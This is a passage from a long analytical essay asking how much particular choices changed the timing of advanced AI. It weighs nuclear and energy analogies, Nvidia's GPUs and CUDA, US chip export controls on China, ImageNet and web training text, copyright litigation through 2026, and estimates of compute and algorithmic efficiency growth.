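Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power, which seems to show that people can turn down a useful technology, was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI. No other weapon is nearly as powerful, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They also cite failed controls on other technologies. For example, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

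One can read the record on nuclear weapons the other way. Only nine countries have them, and rich countries such as Japan and Germany could probably build them but have not. This restraint has limited who has the weapons, but it came too late to affect the date of the first bomb, so it is more relevant to how advanced AI spreads than to when it arrives.

Drago takes a different lesson from energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels when governments began to subsidise them, but people worried about the climate paid for their development until they became cheap enough to compete. He concludes that societies can create substitutes that make a harmful technology easier to give up. He calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. He also cites the Apollo programme, which he thinks produced technologies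 that might otherwise not have existed for decades.

These examples are better evidence that money can speed up a technology than that anyone can delay one, but they are still evidence against a fixed timetable. If governments could advance solar power and spaceflight by paying for them before they were profitable, the early donors to AI labs might have done something similar.

Human cloning is the hardest case for the fixed-order thesis, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Someone with more faith in restrictions could say that countries have refused a feasible technology for all that time. Both readings fit the facts. Because cloning offers so little immediate gain, it is weak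 evidence about whether countries could resist AI. But a generation's delay, if anything like it were possible for AI, would be far larger than any of the speed-ups in dispute.

Drago objects that no evidence could refute the thesis. If people do without a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if it arrives centuries late, they can say that it still arrived. He also notes that the claim narrows during the essay, from technologies in general to those with decisive advantages.

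The complaint is justified where people judge the advantage only after they know the outcome. A fairer test would rank technologies by their expected advantages before anyone knew which restrictions had worked. Barnett and colleagues offer only a few chosen cases, which have the same weakness as a list of independent inventions. For AI, however, they do commit to a prediction that attempts to forgo full automation will fail. A lasting worldwide ban would prove them wrong, but a ten-year delay would not.

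### The decisions behind AI as choices

Drago considers the modern AI industry a trillion-dollar example of differential development. Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Drago writes that it then released ChatGPT even though most people inside the company did not believe it would succeed. He concludes that such choices have brought general intelligence decades closer, and notes that experts' timelines have shortened sharply since 2020.

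The three examples make it hard to argue that ordinary profit-seeking explains everything. They show that people had a choice, but they don't show that the date depended on it. If Google had kept the transformer secret, another group might have published something comparable a year later.

There is also little evidence for the figure of "decades". Experts shorten their timelines when AI speeds up, but also when they discover that the problem was easier than they had thought. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a one-off gain would have to be a factor of 10²⁰ to bring progress forward by twenty years. Drago would need to show that these decisions raised the rate of growth and kept it high for a long time. They may have, since a surge of investment followed ChatGPT, but the fact that people had choices doesn't establish it.

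### Eventual arrival and the date of arrival

The two sides are closer on timing than their rhetoric suggests. Barnett and colleagues grant that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help them hasten it.

Drago sees a contradiction here and compares them to Karl Marx, who called for a revolution that he believed history had already guaranteed. There is no contradiction if the outcome is certain but the date is open, because people can speed up something that would have happened anyway. But if the date is open, they can't use the thesis to show that OpenAI or its funders made no difference to it. The thesis also doesn't settle the moral question of whether inevitability excuses the people who speed things up.

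In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the determinism but objects to the conclusion. Keller argues that Canada, Australia, India and the United States were all going to become independent of Britain, but by very different routes, and India's involved hundreds of thousands of deaths. Similarly, a faster transition to advanced AI leaves society less time to prepare.

An invention also seems more inevitable the more loosely it is described. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the electric incandescent light bulb was bound to appear, but that a bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo was not. By the same logic, computers that converse fluently may have been inevitable while a free chatbot in November 2022 was not. Similarly, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy expects the major technological paradigms to appear eventually, but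 thinks policy can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details, partly because a technology with an early lead attracts more investment and tends to keep the lead.

One study, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, estimated how long major inventions waited after they had become straightforward to make. Of 60 inventions from after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make, and all appeared within fifty. Waits used to be longer, and 29 of the 30 inventions that took more than a century date from before 1900. This is some of the best support for the trend argument, since it suggests people now exploit opportunities fairly quickly. It also leaves room for one group to change an invention's date by several years.

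By that measure, two years was a short wait for GPT-4. But the estimate behind that figure is based on Nvidia's revenue and takes the supply of chips as given. Nvidia had so many chips to sell by 2020 partly because researchers and companies had spent the previous decade buying them for neural networks.

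## Gaming chips and the makers of AI hardware

People bought Nvidia's chips to play video games long before most of its customers wanted them for neural networks. That early demand had nothing to do with AI, so the GPU is one of the best examples for the trend argument. But a graphics chip is hard to use for anything except graphics until someone writes software for it, and Nvidia worked on that software for years when few people wanted it.

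### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and a computer running a game has to calculate the colour of each one, often 60 times a second. It runs much the same short program for every pixel, multiplying and adding numbers that represent things like the angle of a surface and the brightness of the light. The calculation for one pixel doesn't depend on the result for its neighbour, so a chip can work on many pixels at once.

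Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. In a layer of 1,000 artificial neurons with 1,000 inputs, each neuron multiplies every input by a separate parameter and adds up the products, so the layer needs a million multiplications for a single example. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so a chip can calculate them all at the same time. Training relies mostly on similar multiplications.

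A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a computer, has to run any program well, including programs in which every step depends on the one before. So its designers devote much of the chip to memory and control circuits that keep a few sequences of instructions moving quickly. GPU designers use more of the chip for arithmetic. According to *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, an essay on the history of machine learning, Nvidia's 8800 GTX graphics card from 2006 had 128 small processors, while Intel's Core 2 Extreme from the same year had four faster ones.

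The extra processors don't help if they have to wait for data. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers on a graphics card took about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time, and moving the numbers on and off the card took the rest. They therefore kept the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches.

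### From graphics cards to AlexNet

Early graphics cards offered programmers a fixed set of functions. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let them write short programs, and researchers began to express other problems as graphics operations. Buck and Purcell, in *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, mention more than a dozen published papers on calculations unrelated to images.

Ian Buck, then a graduate student at Stanford, wanted programmers to be able to use graphics cards without having to present their calculations as graphics tasks. *Brook for GPUs*, a 2004 paper by Buck, Foley and colleagues, presented Brook, an extension of the programming language C. A programmer could write an ordinary calculation in Brook, and the compiler would translate it into instructions for a graphics card. Nvidia hired Buck that year, and he began the project that became CUDA, Nvidia's system for general programming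 on its GPUs, which the company announced in 2006 and released in 2007. Nvidia had no clear idea who would use it. According to *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, the suggested uses included oil exploration, stock-market models and physics simulations, and few people outside universities took an interest.

Raina and colleagues were among the first to show what CUDA could do for large neural networks. They trained networks on a desktop computer's GPU and on its dual-core CPU. The GPU was between 12 and 72 times faster, with the greatest advantage for large networks. For a network with 45 million parameters, a million training examples took about 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had fewer than four million parameters.

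AlexNet followed in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they trained its 60 million parameters in five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers expected to improve on this "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", which is close to the trend argument.

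However, they also wrote their own fast GPU code and used a simpler formula for each neuron's output. The formula made a small test network learn six times faster, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. CUDA had also been available for five years by then, so cheap parallel computing did not lead to the result immediately.

### How long deep learning would have waited

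The best measurement of what GPUs added comes from two attempts at nearly the same experiment. In 2012 a Google team trained a network on ten million unlabeled images from YouTube and found that some of its neurons had come to respond to faces. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 1,000 machines for three days (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012). A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the work at Stanford with gaming cards (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013).

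| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, small system | Stanford, large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | About 1 billion | About 1 billion | 11 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Approximate cost | $1 million | $20,000 | Not reported |

The costs come from The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took them from Wired. The Register gives $20,000 as the cost of the 16-machine system, but its 64 cards alone would have cost about $32,000, at about $500 each. The figure fits the three-machine system, and implies that the same training cost about a fiftieth as much.

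Faster chips account for only part of the saving. Ordinary network cables would have left the GPUs idle, because copying a neural network's parameters between machines would have taken at least eight seconds, while the calculation took milliseconds. Adam Coates, who led the work, and his colleagues used InfiniBand, a much faster connection. In an interview for *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That’ll Supercharge AI* (2015), Coates also credited the economies of a small, closely connected system.

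Suppose GPUs had never existed, budgets had stayed the same, and the computing per dollar from CPUs had doubled every two years. A fiftyfold improvement would have taken about 11 years. The 12-fold and 72-fold advantages that Raina and colleagues measured would have taken about 7 and 12 years. Budgets could have risen, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the delay to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

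AlexNet needed about $1,000 worth of graphics cards. Doing the same work on CPUs, at fifty times the cost, would have taken $50,000 worth of hardware. That was a lot for three university researchers but very little for Google, which had just used a million dollars' worth of machines to detect faces and cats in images. A company could have produced a result like AlexNet on CPUs at about the same time, if someone there had wanted to. The extra cost would have grown with the size of the models, and a $5 million training run would have become a $250 million one. If effective compute had still grown tenfold a year from a base 50 times lower, progress would have been set back by about 20 months. The delay would probably have been longer, because better GPUs supplied part of that growth and researchers who wait weeks for each experiment try fewer ideas.

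A delay of several years therefore seems plausible, and more than a decade seems unlikely. But cheap computing was not enough by itself. The larger Stanford network had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but was slightly worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats. Coates and colleagues concluded that researchers might need new methods to make use of networks that size.

### Nvidia's choice and its substitutes

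Gamers would have paid for fast parallel chips whatever AI researchers had done, so nobody in AI deserves credit or blame for the part of the speedup that came from those chips. CUDA is different, because Nvidia could have kept making graphics cards without it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that putting CUDA on gaming cards raised the company's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How the Company Survived an Existential Threat*. At that margin, a card that sold for $100 cost $65 to make, and a 50% increase would take the cost to $97.50, leaving almost no profit. Huang has an obvious interest in presenting this as a brave bet, but Stephen Witt, who wrote a book about the company, gives a similar account. In *The rocket ship keeps going off* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Witt says that Nvidia built the technology "without any users,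 without any customers", and that its share price fell or stagnated for ten years.

A less patient company might have dropped the project. Even then, researchers would have had other ways to program graphics cards. Brook already existed, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, released its own version in 2007. OpenCL, an open standard that works on chips from several manufacturers, appeared about a year later, though its designers had CUDA to learn from. If researchers had relied on these tools, AlexNet might have come a year or two later, but this is a guess.

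CUDA may have made more difference after 2012, when Nvidia began to write software specifically for neural networks. *TensorFlow* (2016), which presents Google's machine-learning software, reports that one version of Nvidia's neural-network library ran several popular image models two to four times faster than an earlier version. At tenfold growth a year, the simple formula puts that gain at four to seven months if nobody else had supplied it. Such software has proved hard to copy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

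Google designed another substitute, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip specifically for machine learning that it made public in 2016. In Google's tests, the TPU ran the company's own workloads 15 to 30 times faster than a combination of GPU and CPU. Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that Google chose flattering comparisons, since it did not rush to sell the chips widely. Even so, a rich company could evidently design a serious alternative once it knew that neural networks were worth the money. GPUs had helped to show that they were, so Google might not have built the TPU as early without Nvidia.

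### The hardware lottery

The available chips may also have determined which ideas looked good, as the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software people already have, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them slowly, and many people concluded that the methods were poor. Once GPUs became easy to program, neural networks using these old methods began to win contests.

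The Stanford experiment is a small example of this selection. Originally, different neurons in the network took input from different parts of an image, and Coates and colleagues' first GPU code reached less than a third of the card's top speed. They then changed the network so that blocks of neurons took input from the same patch, which turned the calculation into the large, regular multiplications that GPUs do well. This made the main operations two to three times faster. Researchers who make many such changes will end up with networks that fit the chip, and may never learn how good the alternatives were.

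Software adds to the effect. Brian points out that programmers hand-tune GPU code for the operations that popular models use. A model that needs a new operation starts out slower, so researchers have a reason to stay with existing operations.

Hooker's argument partly supports both sides. If neural networks won because they suited chips built for games, the individual researchers who backed them mattered less than they appear to. But a different chip might have favoured a different method, so the path to current AI was less fixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Hooker's argument also makes it harder to estimate the delay without GPUs. Researchers with only CPUs would probably have put more effort into methods that suited CPUs, and some of those might have worked well. Nobody can say how well, because the losing methods never received comparable money or attention.

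### The factories behind the chips

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's leading AI chips. A chip factory coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive material, then shines light through or off a pattern to print the circuit. It repeats this for many layers. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

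With so few suppliers, one company's failure could delay the whole industry. Chinese firms have spent years trying to replace both companies and are still far behind. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate that 26% of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, work properly, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC would need about three and a half times as much silicon as TSMC to make the same number of working chips of the same size. In 2023 a Shanghai company announced a less advanced lithography machine, but it has never gone into use.

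This makes ASML and TSMC hard to replace in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier events in dispute. Chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2019, and the chips used to train AlexNet and GPT-3 did not need it. ASML's monopoly also doesn't show that nobody else would have invented an EUV machine, because potential rivals had less reason to keep trying once ASML was ahead. If ASML had never pursued EUV, the largest effects would probably have been on AI in the 2020s.

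### Export controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when AI developers can't buy the chips they want.

Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, which SpaceX's AI division owns in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, measured by the chips' maximum number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1,112,000 for the Tennessee site. For each H100-equivalent, Huawei's site is estimated to cost about two and a half times as much and to use about two and a half times as much electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero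 no los chips*, reporting on Epoch AI's analysis, concludes that China is short of chips rather than electricity, and that the gap in computing power will not close this decade.

Comparing single sites can mislead, since a country may spread its chips over many. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, though with great uncertainty. Colossus 2 alone has about 40% as much.

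Chinese models, however, are only some months behind the best American ones, a shorter lag than the simple model from earlier would predict. If the largest training runs differed by as much as the two data centers, a 14-fold gap with tenfold growth a year would mean a lag of about 14 months.

The difference probably has several causes. Developers rarely use a whole data center for one training run, and three companies share Colossus 2. Most of Horinger's capacity opened only in May and August 2026, too late for many of the models people now compare. Chinese developers can also read American research, study American products and rent chips abroad.

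The controls have also had gaps. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* attributes much of China's useful computing power to smuggled Nvidia chips, weaker chips that Nvidia could sell legally, and Huawei chips built around parts that TSMC made. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* counts 2.9 million of those parts, enough for well over a million AI chips. So the controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but they haven't cut developers off.

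Some of the remaining scarcity is China's own choice. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new data centers with state funding to use only domestic chips. The export controls have also given Huawei and its suppliers a reason to improve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

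The case is good evidence that a country with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leaders while it can learn from them. It doesn't show how much the controls slowed China, because nobody knows whether Chinese developers would have caught up or taken the lead with free access to Nvidia's chips.

It is even weaker evidence about the date of AGI. When chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to American companies, which could bring the most advanced models forward slightly. Withholding chips from everyone would be a very different policy. Chinese developers have been able to follow companies that had the chips, but in a worldwide shortage they would have no better-equipped company to follow.

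## Training data from the internet

The web, like the gaming chip, grew for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. People posted photographs for their friends, argued on forums and wrote encyclopedia articles for free. By about 2010 they had put billions of pictures and pages online that anyone with a fast connection could copy. Turning these into training data still took work, much more for pictures than for text.

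### ImageNet

Researchers usually need correctly labelled pictures to train a network to recognise objects. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had just moved to Princeton, set out to collect them for nearly every kind of named object. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories. For the new one, ImageNet, she chose about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning.

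Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Li's applications for federal grants also failed.

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe sending the name of each category to several image search engines, along with synonyms and translations into four other languages, and collecting more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Only about a tenth of search results were accurate, so people had to check them. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) calculated that checking the candidates for 40,000 categories would take 19 years of non-stop work if three people looked at every image and each person checked two images a second.

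In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers looked at a page of candidate images and clicked on those that showed a given object. Because workers made mistakes and disagreed, the team had at least ten of them vote on each image in a sample from each category. The team used this sample to calculate how reliable each pattern of votes was, then collected votes on each remaining image until it was confident enough in the label. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat took more votes than confirming that it showed a cat. Other people checked a sample of the results and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

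ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December, and 11 million by April 2010. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. The final dataset had about 14 million images.

A later project gives a rough idea of the cost. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes relabelling 1.28 million ImageNet images through Mechanical Turk, for $20,304 in pay and a fee of about $4,061. At that price per image, checking all 14 million images three times would cost about $800,000, and ten times about $2.7 million. These figures only indicate the scale, because the original workers also had to reject a great many unsuitable pictures and their pay may have been different. Such a sum was a lot for a university group, and Li recalls two years "on the knife-edge of our finances", but a large technology company could easily have afforded it.

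### Whether someone else would have built it

In 2010 Li started an annual contest using 1.4 million of the images. Older methods won the first two years with small improvements, and entries fell from 35 to 29. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right, and reluctantly held the third contest, which AlexNet won.

ImageNet had several rivals, which Deng and colleagues and Li and Deng list:

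| Dataset | Images | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (2005) | 30,000 | About 200 categories |
| PASCAL VOC (2005–2012) | 30,000 | 20 categories |
| ESP game (2006) | Millions | Only 60,000 were public |
| Lotus Hill (2007) | 50,000 | About 200 categories, available only for purchase |
| Tiny Images (2008) | 80 million | 32 by 32 pixels, with most labels wrong |

Tiny Images came closest to ImageNet. It also collected pictures by sending the words in WordNet to search engines, so two groups had the same idea at about the same time. However, nobody was paid to check the Tiny Images results, and Deng and colleagues found that a simple recognition method worked better on checked images than on unchecked ones. Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote AlexNet's code, had earlier helped to label 60,000 of the Tiny Images by hand, so the Toronto group was already looking for better data.

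AlexNet also needed only about a tenth of ImageNet. Checking each of those 1.28 million images ten times would have cost about $240,000 at the 2021 price. Search engines, WordNet and Mechanical Turk were available by the end of 2005, so a less ambitious group could have built an adequate dataset before 2012. Li says nobody did because "people did not believe in data". ImageNet supports the contingency argument better than the gaming chip does, because the tools were available but most researchers saw no reason to use them.

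It is harder to judge how long the delay would have been without Li. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a plan to label more than 2.5 million objects through Mechanical Turk, but ImageNet had already succeeded by then. A delay of one to three years in image recognition seems plausible. The delay to language models would probably have been shorter, since strong results in speech recognition could have persuaded companies to invest in neural networks anyway. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used Nvidia GPUs to train a network to recognise speech, and Hinton was surprised by how good the results were.

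### Web pages as training text

Language models don't need a labeled dataset like ImageNet, because the next word in any document serves as the right answer. Developers only have to copy the text, and a non-profit called Common Crawl had been doing that for years. Gil Elbaz, who had sold a company to Google, founded it in 2007 to keep the web open. According to *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, Common Crawl's archive holds more than 250 billion pages, and Elbaz intended it for people who study the web or build search engines.

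Much of this text is poor training material, such as navigation menus, cookie notices and duplicates. To select better text for GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit, a forum where people post links and vote on them. Users had already voted for what they liked to read, so OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to choose pages. It collected the pages linked from posts with a score of at least three, which produced about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

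OpenAI used a much larger mixture for GPT-3. It measured the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens and sampled more often from the sources it considered better. Training therefore covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

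None of this text depended on anyone in AI. Even Common Crawl had substitutes, since Google and Microsoft kept copies of the web for their search engines, and OpenAI had already collected the Reddit pages itself. Without Common Crawl, a well-funded lab might have lost some months building its own collection, and university researchers would have lost more.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for large language models from scratch. The estimate assumes that workers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even then, for most of the 64 models studied, writing the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. By the same method, the 499 billion tokens OpenAI gathered for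 GPT-3 would have cost about $800 million. No lab would have paid that in 2020, so large language models could hardly have begun without text that people had written for other reasons. But because the text already existed, its owners might have accepted far less than the cost of writing it anew for permission to use it.

### The missing lawsuits

Copyright automatically protects most of what people publish online. Website owners can also forbid copying in their terms of service, or use a file called robots.txt to ask web crawlers to stay away. Following the file's requests is voluntary, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI developers routinely ignore them.

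Until about 2023, few copyright owners sued AI developers. Many of the datasets came from universities and non-profits, and early language models wrote too badly to compete with a newspaper. American precedent also discouraged lawsuits. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the scanning was fair use. Fair use allows people to use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, especially for a new purpose that doesn't harm the market for the original.

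In one early case, in 2020, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS, a small company that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material. But the big cases against chatbot makers, including one by the New York Times against OpenAI, began only after ChatGPT had shown owners how valuable their text was. Websites then tightened their terms. By one estimate, Common Crawl lost access to a quarter of the highest-quality data, but the leading labs had already copied much of it.

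### Rulings and settlements in 2025 and 2026

American courts have since reached different conclusions:

- **Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025.** Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a general library was not. Goodwin Procter's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains that Anthropic had obtained 7 million pirated copies and had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown them away. Alsup allowed the scanning.
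- **Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025.** Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because thirteen authors had offered too little evidence of harm. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that Chhabria expected such copying to be illegal in many other cases, so that companies would generally have to pay.
- **The Anthropic settlement, July 2026.** A judge approved a $1.5 billion payment for the pirated copies. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.
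- **Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, September 2026.** In apparently the first federal appeals ruling on AI training, the court decided that ROSS's copying was not fair use. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) stresses that ROSS had built a competing product, and that its tool returned existing passages and could not write new text.

The judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that Chhabria considered it circular to count them, because owners lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. The appeals court counted the developing market for training licences against ROSS without addressing that objection.

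In the largest case, which is still open, publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works against OpenAI, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Courts have tested website terms even less. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, and a court has let the suit proceed on claims of breach of contract and unfair competition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

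### What earlier payment would have cost

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The Anthropic settlement equals about a fifth of that. By the simple formula from earlier, losing a fifth of its compute to pay for data would have delayed OpenAI by five or six weeks. A lab with $3 billion to spend would have lost half its compute and been delayed by about three and a half months.

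However, the settlement is a poor guide to the price of data. It compensated for piracy, and it let Anthropic avoid a trial at which damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). It also covered only a small part of the pirated library. At $3,000 each, all 7 million copies would have cost $21 billion.

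Labs were also much poorer when they started. If a book contains about 100,000 tokens, GPT-3's two book collections held the equivalent of 670,000 books. At $3,000 each, these would have cost $2 billion, which OpenAI could not have paid in 2020. Buying printed copies at $20 each, as Alsup's ruling allows, would have cost about $13 million. OpenAI could also have left the books out, since they made up only 16% of the training mix.

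Web pages would have been a bigger problem, because most don't identify their authors in a form that software can read. If the law had required permission for every page, a lab could not have found most of the people it needed to ask. It could have bought text in bulk from publishers and large websites, as several labs now do, and added public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal and Raffel list open collections with hundreds of billions to trillions of words, enough for a model the size of GPT-3. But those collections came several years after GPT-3, and their contents differ a lot from ordinary web text. Several months to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay for a model like GPT-3. Labs might also have trained abroad, since Japan changed its law in 2018 to allow most copying for data analysis.

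Early copyright enforcement could have done more damage to the small projects that came first. ImageNet's makers copied photographs without asking the people who took them. At $1 per picture, licences would have cost $14 million, several times the likely cost of the labels. Common Crawl could not have negotiated with the owners of billions of pages, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. If those projects had stopped, AI companies might have started years later, even if they can afford to pay for data today.

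Copyright law would probably have restricted such projects less than commercial ones. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that using works for non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the resulting system doesn't reproduce them. Researchers could also have used openly licensed photographs, such as the roughly 100 million that Yahoo released in 2014. Still, a group as short of money as Li's might have given up at the first threat of a lawsuit, even if it would have won the case.

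Enforcement against companies alone, starting around 2019, would therefore probably have delayed them by months, or perhaps a year or two. A strict rule against all unlicensed copying, starting in 2007, might have delayed the whole field by several years. But American courts were unlikely to go that far, because such a rule would also have outlawed ordinary search engines, which have to copy pages to index them.

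## The transformer and the growth of computing power

By the mid-2010s AI developers had suitable chips and billions of pages of text, but the neural networks they used for language made poor use of both. The transformer, which eight researchers at Google published in 2017, made better use of them. If a few such ideas produced most of the later progress, one group could have slowed the field by missing them or keeping them secret, but if the progress came mainly from computing power, any company with enough money could have achieved it.

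### How fast compute and efficiency grew

Compute is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of its training text. Compute for notable models grows 4.1 times a year, which amounts to about 5.5 million-fold in eleven years. Epoch AI puts the growth rate since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, and most of that growth came from higher spending. This complicates the trend argument, because somebody had to decide to pay for each larger training run.

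Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from the results of 231 models on Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. They then fitted a formula in which the passing years make both parameters (*N*) and data (*D*) count for more:

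*loss = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β*

Here *t* is time in years, *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods let the same resources achieve more, and the other letters are constants. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023 that is a 22,000-fold gain, or about threefold a year. Later papers usually date the gain from 2012, which makes the yearly rate lower. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

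Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Better methods and larger models had also arrived together, so their effects were hard to separate.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula assumes every lab has equally good methods in a given year. In fact, labs know how good their methods are when they decide how much data to use. If labs with better methods tend to use less data, the formula understates the value of data and overstates progress over time. Experiments that hold the method fixed put *β* at about 0.37, while the 2024 estimate was about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass estimate was that the yearly rate might be nine times too high.

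Because the gains compound, applying this correction to the whole estimate would cut it from 22,000-fold to about threefold. But the method could also underestimate the rate. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, it returned 93% when labs with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by running experiments that compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for text before 2017. An LSTM processes words in order and keeps a running memory of them.

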